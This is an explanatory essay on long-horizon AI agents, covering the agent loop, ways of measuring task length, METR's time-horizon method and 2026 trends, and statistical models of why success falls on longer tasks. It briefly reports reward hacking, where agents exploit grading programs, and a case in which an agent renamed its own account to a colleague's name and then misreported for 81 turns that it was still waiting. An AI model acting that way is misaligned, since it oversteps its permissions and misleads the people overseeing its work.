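# Long-horizon AI agents: economic value, national security and trust

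## What makes a task long-horizon rather than a series of short ones?

A long-horizon AI agent is a system that pursues a single goal through many steps, where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. It doesn't wait for a new question after each answer, as a chatbot does, but keeps searching, editing and testing, and changes course when something fails. Software engineering is the main use of AI agents so far, accounting for nearly half of a sample of almost a million agent actions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

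Long-horizon agents raise questions about value, danger and trust. A finished piece of work may be worth more than the separate answers that went into it. A system that acts for hours or days can do harm that a single answer cannot. People also have to decide what they can reasonably leave an agent to do, and for how long. These questions all depend on knowing which tasks are long-horizon, and they can't be defined simply as tasks that take a long time.

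### The agent loop

A *model* is a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a payment by itself, but it can do so through *tools*, which are functions it can request by name, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The *environment* is whatever the tools reach, for instance a codebase, a computer network or a market. An *agent* is a model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again.

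The software that runs the loop is called the *harness*. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks inside a better harness.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a model what usually causes double charges. The model can immediately answer that the shop's software probably resends a payment after a slow reply, without checking whether the first attempt went through. This is an atomic task. The model needs only the question and what it learned in training, and its answer changes nothing in the shop.

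Now the developer asks an agent to find the fault and repair it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, a list of tools and some facts about the computer. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes to the user instead of requesting another tool, which may be after hundreds of tool requests. The main output is often the changed code rather than the final message.

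The agent first observes by opening the shop's payment code, and finds that the program does resend payments after a delay. It then chooses an action and changes the environment by editing the code to attach the order number to each payment and reject any second payment with the same number. It runs the shop's tests for feedback. The test for double charges passes, but a test for refunds fails because refunds also carry the order number, so the code rejects them as duplicates. The agent updates its plan, adds the transaction type to the number, and runs the tests again, and they pass.

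The agent learned two kinds of information. It could read the payment code from the start, but it could find out that the refund test failed only after changing the code and running the test on the new version. Before that, even a good engineer could only have guessed that refunds would break.

Agents do not always wait for such results. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a model to carry out everyday requests across simulated phone, payment and email apps. In their opening example, a user wants to pay two friends, Alice and Bob, the amounts they requested by text message. The agent searches the messages, finds two people called Alice, sees that one of them wants a third of a $330 hotel bill, and sends her $110. Before training, the model often wrote several blocks of code at once without seeing what the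 first one did, and used dummy values for things it could have looked up, such as passwords. During training, the needless batching fell about sixfold, and words such as "assuming" became about thirty times rarer in the model's reasoning. Because the training rewarded only completing the task, these changes are decent evidence that waiting for feedback helps to complete it.

Researchers usually write the loop as a *partially observable* decision process, meaning that the agent never sees the whole of the situation in which it acts. In the notation of *ReflectPO* (2026), a training method for long-horizon agents, one step looks like this, with the labels for the particular task left out:

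$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim \mathcal{E}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state of the environment at step $t$, which is everything true of the shop's code and data, including what the agent hasn't seen. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the history $h_t$ (the instructions plus every earlier action and observation). The environment $\mathcal{E}$ then moves to a new state and returns an observation $o_t$, such as a test result. The goal is a condition on the final state. *HyperMCTS* (2026), a planning method for agents, breaks the goal into several objectives, some local and others constraints on the whole. The agent's first repair met the local requirement, "no double charges", but broke the constraint on the whole, "everything else still works".

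In these terms, an atomic task is one where the first action is also the last. In a long task, later actions depend on earlier ones, so the agent has to keep track of what has happened. This is hard because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, its *context window*. Bolin writes that when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. An agent's memory is whatever carries information from earlier steps to later ones, whether that is the full text, a summary or a file of notes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) attributes the difficulty of long work to memory rather than to any individual step, because agents lose track of what the task requires, what they have already done and what they have found out.

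Long-horizon tasks, large context windows and long-term memory are different things, but Chen, Wang and Qu complain that the research literature conflates them. An assistant that remembers a user's favourite airline from one month to the next has long-term memory, yet it may only ever do one-step errands. An agent with a small context window can complete a long task if its harness summarises well.

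### One long task or a thousand short ones

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The same goes for searching ten million words for a few facts. In both cases, someone could divide the work among many people, or many copies of a model, and collect the answers afterwards. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

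The two cases differ in whether later steps depend on earlier ones. Nothing a solver learns in problem 17 changes the right move in problem 18. In the shop, the second edit makes sense only because the refund test failed, and that test failed only because of the first edit. Ten agents splitting this repair would therefore mostly have to wait for one another.

Many requests mix dependent and independent steps. An agent must read Alice's message before paying her, but paying Bob doesn't depend on paying Alice, so two agents could make the payments at the same time. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reasonably call this a long-horizon problem, since a single agent has to make both payments correctly. But the chain of dependent steps is shorter than the full list of actions.

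The boundary is also unclear for very long tasks. METR asks that a task be one that cannot be "trivially" split, but companies routinely divide large projects among their staff. Doing so takes agreed interfaces, meetings, and somebody to make sure the parts fit, so whether a project qualifies depends on what counts as trivial. According to a 2026 METR note by one of the researchers behind the time-horizon measure, most human projects that last months involve working with other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with a person. An AI with a three-year time horizon might therefore replace somebody who reports to a manager, or only somebody who works entirely alone. The note says there is no right answer, since no task in the set could settle the question.

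### Measuring length

People who call one task longer than another may be counting quite different things.

| Measure | What it counts | What can change it while the task stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Tool requests, or turns of the loop | Failed attempts, waiting, several commands bundled into one |
| Tokens | Fragments of text that the model reads and writes | Bulky files, wordy reasoning |
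| Clock time | Time from start to finish | Faster computers, slow tests, pauses for a person's reply |
| Human time | Time that a skilled person would need | The person's skill and familiarity with the work |
| Lasting changes | Alterations that remain in the environment | Mistaken or repeated actions |

A run can involve many actions but leave few lasting changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only its two lasting changes, the renamed account and the misdirected message, matter to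 anyone who has to clean up.

Most of that run was waiting, which adds turns and minutes without adding any dependence. A shop whose tests take all night would stretch the payment repair over several days, and the repair would be no more intricate for it. Failed attempts have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon that a task requires from the horizon that a run realises, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Had the agent in the shop needed six tries to satisfy the refund test, its log would look like the record of a much bigger job. (The extra tries are real work in one respect: the agent has to remember them, and each is another chance to go wrong.)

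Step counts are a doubtful way to decide whether a task is long-horizon, because they depend on who attempts the task and with what tools. METR finds that AI agents usually take fewer actions than people on the tasks the agents complete, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. Chen, Wang and Qu nonetheless define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it, and treat that number as a property of the task, whoever attempts it. Wang and colleagues reject any single step count and call a task long-horizon when success really depends on carrying information forward, keeping dependent steps consistent with one another, or recovering from errors over many rounds of action and result. Their definition is better, even though it doesn't provide a convenient number.

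Token counts and clock time are no more dependable as substitutes. Runs in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, can exceed 20 million tokens even though the individual decisions are simple. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. At that time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. These figures are compatible because the first measures how long the agent ran in everyday use, with people interrupting, while the second measures how long a person would have needed.

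Human time has become the usual measure of task length since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed it. That paper defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a given rate, usually 50%. The measure does not account for how fast the agent types or how often it fails along the way. The METR note describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace. It does not measure how long an AI can work unattended. The human times are for a skilled newcomer, who is closer to a freelancer on the first day than to somebody who knows the codebase. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent measurements of today's agents on this scale.

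The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* criticises this yardstick, arguing that the difficulty of a task is not, in general, a function of the time it takes. It also doubts that anyone could describe what set Isaac Newton or James Watt apart in terms of the "time horizon" of their minds. Some evidence supports the objection. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance coding jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price ought to track the hours of work involved. The METR note offers no explanation for this. Human time is probably best used to compare tasks of a similar kind. It also cannot show by itself that a task is long-horizon. The thousand maths problems would take a person a thousand hours, so the test of dependence has to come before the measure of time.

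Lasting changes get the least attention of the five measures and may deserve more. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. But the company could not link the actions into complete runs, so these data don't show what share of long runs include at least one irreversible action.

### Horizon and autonomy

A task's horizon is how far its dependent steps extend, regardless of the agent's autonomy, which is how much of the work it does without a person's approval. An agent on a long task can therefore still be closely supervised. The developer at the shop could approve every command, or go to lunch and come back to a finished repair, and the refund test would fail at the same point either way.

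Many short tasks run with high autonomy. When Anthropic had Claude rate groups of agent actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, routine health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 and automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6. Autonomy can also change while the tasks stay the same. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default, but on most individual and team plans an automated check now reviews actions by default instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

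Many users had already moved in that direction on their own. In the February figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from checking each step to intervening when something looked wrong.

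In practice, a longer horizon leads to more autonomy, because approving every step becomes tedious as the steps multiply. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Part of that gap may arise because experienced users take on more of the complex tasks, and they approve fewer actions by hand whatever they are working on.

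## How long are the tasks that AI agents can now complete?

The best public AI models now complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, according to measurements that Kinniment and colleagues at METR published in November 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that when the company's researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents working without help succeeded at 46% of them. These tasks are about a tenth as long as METR's, yet agents succeed at them no more often, which METR's method of measurement helps explain.

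### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. The suite it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from another called RE-Bench. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agent, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt counts for less. For 29% of the tasks,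 METR had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

The agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail. METR also checks for reward hacking, where an agent scores well by exploiting the marking program instead of doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them before the results count.

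These results give a success rate for each task, and METR fits a curve through them:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction $t/h$ is 1 and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, for example, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). An 80% chance of success requires $(25/137)^b$ to equal one quarter, which gives a $b$ of about 0.815. The curve then predicts 66% success on a one-hour task and 26% on a task that takes a full eight-hour workday.

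The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The 80% horizon also depends partly on results from harder tasks, because two numbers determine the whole curve. METR acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at hard tasks.

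A horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent runs. The agents METR tests are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 27 hours.

Even at its 50% horizon, an agent can complete some tasks reliably and fail others every time. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks. A user's success rate can be far above 50% or as low as zero, depending on which tasks they give the agent.

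### The trend up to November 2026

When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, the leading model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours at the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 tasks in the suite estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

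METR's November update added tasks estimated to take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

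Some news coverage overstated the result. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a description of these tasks as taking about a work week, but 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days.

The faster pace was visible well before November. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score). The November figures show no slowdown so far.

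The old and new results don't belong on a single trend line, however. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would have become almost 70 hours by November. Either the new suite gives lower horizons than the old one or the February figure was too high, and there is good evidence for the second explanation. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative", but her original guess now looks close.

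### How precise are the figures?

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. About 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a few tasks at the long end could change the result a lot. In a March 2026 analysis, METR left out the tasks whose text is public, and the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to a little over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

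Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve, which can give a better agent a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR counted all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and as much as doubled 80% horizons.

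Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. So a task that an expert puts at 27 hours could plausibly take seven hours or more than a hundred. These errors partly cancel out across many tasks, but the tasks measured as longest tend to be overestimated. METR's rough correction for this would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out no change or a cut of 60%.

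This problem has probably grown, because most human times in the November suite are estimates, as Faisal notes. Estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. An increase makes sense because people who run out of time or give up would mostly have been slow, so leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is. Another plausible correction lowers the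 horizons by a similar amount.

The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between last year's horizon and this year's stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, though the available data can't test this. If it did, the measured times for long tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and the true trend is steeper than the published one.

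The length of tasks that AI can complete can double at a steady rate while their difficulty rises unevenly. METR's model assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that growth is exponential. Their result mostly makes the progress of earlier models less impressive, since GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and its successors still had to pass through the range where difficulty hardly rises.

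The trend is also a poor basis for forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the data from METR's earlier suite. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

### Tasks without an answer key

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can grade. METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and standards that a program can't check. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and follow-up work found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests. A colleague might reject code that passes every test. METR also found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the horizons varied widely in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude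 across all economically valuable tasks.

The November update tested judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored as possible additions to their own research. The staff found none of them useful, though Faisal said Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly models are improving at them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

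In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary office work. Six leading models were given real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where the test took place, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. This result can't be converted into a time horizon, because a model could do nine-tenths of a task well and still miss the standard. But it suggests that even when agents finish a task, their work is often not good enough.

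### What OpenAI's researchers delegated

OpenAI's November report covers work that people actually wanted done. In March 2026, agents completed without help 23% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By November, they completed 46%.

The average combines kinds of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (the software that runs a finished model). An average like this can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers delegated only those two kinds of work. If checks went from a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from about 39% to 52%.

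OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year. In September, an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If the tasks within the two-to-four-hour band also became harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved. But researchers also learn what agents are good at and stop delegating other tasks, which biases the rise upward. For the same reason, 46% is probably higher than the rate agents would achieve on all two-to-four-hour tasks in the laboratory.

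Success and length also mean something different for delegated work. In METR's older suite, a program checks whether the agent passed, and for most tasks the human time comes from timing people who did the same work. Delegated work rarely has an automatic test or a timed human attempt. Instead, the researcher who wanted the result decides whether it is good enough. That standard is more useful than an automatic test but less consistent, since two researchers can easily disagree about whether a half-right analysis was a success.

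According to the September report, OpenAI had also reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks only if the system completes the longer tasks just some of the time, or if well-defined tasks are a small part of what researchers delegate.

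### Do benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do?

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark designers favour tasks that a machine can mark, and so choose problems that are tidier than real work. He compares METR's estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how agents perform inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, he finds time horizons in real work of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates for the same models are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He adds that the gap has grown since June.

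Naam's post lists three objections from critics, including one to his choice of index. He derives his benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and converts that score into METR's units, so the horizons are not METR measurements. His most dramatic comparisons set a horizon of 26.7 hours, reconstructed for the best models on 1 September, against about 12 minutes at OpenAI (a ratio of 133) and about nine minutes at Google (a ratio of 177). But METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and the horizon at 80% must be much shorter. It would be about five hours if success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, or about two and a half if the decline is as shallow as for Opus 4.6.

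Measuring both sides at both success rates gives a smaller gap, though still a wide one.

| Success rate | METR's tasks, best public models | Delegated work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | A little over 2 hours at OpenAI (calculated from the 46% figure) |
| 80% | About 2.5 to 5 hours (calculated from the 50% figure) | 9 minutes at Google, 12 to 16 minutes at OpenAI |

The ratio is about 12 at 50% success and between 10 and 35 at 80%. The gap is large, as Naam says, but the ratios of 133 and 177 exaggerate it.

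Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist, or for a speed-up that the hardware does not allow. Such tasks reduce an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed 80% of the time overall. On a curve like GPT-5's, that share of impossible tasks would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length and the 50% horizon to about two-thirds. If 20% or more of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap at 80%, but not a twelvefold gap at 50%.

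The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Its models set several of METR's records, and Naam uses little data from the company because it has published less about its internal work than OpenAI has. This could explain some of the gap between the best models anywhere and the work done at OpenAI, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare benchmark estimates with real work for the same companies' models.

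Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in who is being timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and it says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. If OpenAI's two to four hours refer to its own researchers, who know the code and the earlier experiments, the same task might take one of METR's contractors a day or more. Some of the delegated tasks would then be much longer by METR's measure than they appear.

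Naam's claim that the gap is widening looks weaker than his claim that it exists. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means that the 50% horizon grew about 3.6 times. Since this took eight months, the horizon doubled roughly every four months, close to the pace METR reports. Naam's own comparison shows much slower growth, but it uses the 80% horizon. If a fixed share of the tasks were impossible, they would hold down the horizon at that level even as agents improved.

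## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. In the simplest model, a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$ however the others went, and a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then $p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Small differences in $p$ become very large ones over many steps.

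| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Longest task with at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it more than a third of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short-task tests can hide progress. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it reaches a success rate $s$ on tasks of about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds less than one point to the score on single-step tasks, but lets the agent complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

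The formula $p^n$ assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. In the online shop, the agent's first edit broke refunds, but a test exposed the fault and the agent fixed it. Under the formula, the task would have failed at that first edit. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, an average of one step in 1,000 leaves an error behind, and success on a 1,000-step task rises from 0.004% to 37%. Feedback at the end of a task also helps. If a final test catches every wrong result and the agent can start again, its chance of completing the 100-step task within three attempts is 75%, compared with 37% for a single attempt.

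Success on long tasks therefore depends on the rate of uncorrected errors, which varies with the environment as well as the model. A codebase with good tests exposes many mistakes within minutes. An agent that negotiates by email may see no sign of a mistake for a week, and it can't take back a message it has sent. Errors also aren't independent, because an agent that misreads the request at the start can get every later step wrong.

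### Half-lives and declining hazards

Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so researchers measure a task's length in human time, the time a person would take to do it, instead of counting steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the simplest model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The model assumes a constant *hazard rate*, which means that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in the next minute of human time at any point in the task.

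The model follows from $p^n$. Cut a task of $t$ minutes into $n$ equal pieces, give each piece a chance $\lambda t/n$ of failing, and let the pieces become very small:

$$S(t) = \lim_{n \to \infty}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate and $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

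Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading AI model at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio of a quarter close enough to his prediction, given the noise. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

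People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks. They succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve combines results from people of different ability.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible model, the Weibull curve, to agents and people alike:

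$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k}, \qquad \text{hazard rate} = \frac{k}{c}\left(\frac{t}{c}\right)^{k-1}$$

The number $c$ sets the scale, and the shape $k$ sets how the hazard changes. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if $k$ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant hazard. He put the typical $k$ for agents at about 0.6, with little change as models improved, and $k$ for people at about 0.37.

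With a shape parameter of 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour. An agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% if the hazard were constant. But it would complete only 63% of tasks half as long as its horizon, compared with 71%.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 and extends it with three curves. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, has a slope $b$ of 0.8, close to GPT-5's.

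| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Log-logistic, $b = 0.8$ | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes | 14% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has fitted these slopes to the November models. The curves meet at 27 hours, but their horizons differ by a factor of two at 80% success and a factor of 17 at 99%. Fitted curves can differ even more. Ord notes a Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. The log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

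### Why one curve cannot show what happens within a task

Each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks. The curve compares one-hour tasks with ten-hour tasks, and contains no observation of an agent one hour into a ten-hour task. A falling hazard on this curve therefore does not show that an agent which has survived the first few hours of a task is likely to finish it.

Differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, whatever their length. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of eleven-hour tasks. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall by three-quarters, because success drops by 28% over the first hour of length and by only 7% between the tenth and the eleventh. The harder tasks contribute almost no successes at ten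 hours, so the curve there reflects the easier ones.

Ord had warned of this in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce any log-logistic curve with a slope $b$ of 1 or less. A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can do the same if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The curve with a slope of 0.8 is compatible with a within-task hazard that falls (shape 0.8), stays constant (shape 1) or rises steeply (shape 2). All three produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

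Running each task more than once helps show whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks of a given length. If those tasks are equally hard for it, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it instead always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, both runs will succeed half of the time.

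Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes. To succeed twice, an agent has to get through the task's whole hazard twice. With a constant hazard, that is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. With a rising hazard, a task less than twice as long is already as hard, and with a falling hazard the equivalent task is more than twice as long. In symbols, the chance that both runs succeed is

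$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

where $k$ is now the shape within a task. At the 50% horizon of the curve with a slope of 0.8, both runs would succeed 33% of the time if $k$ is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2.

The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same for long tasks as for short ones, and that METR's curve has the right form. But runs launched together may share a server fault, which would make the hazard appear to rise. The estimate describes what happens within a task only if the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length, which Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*.

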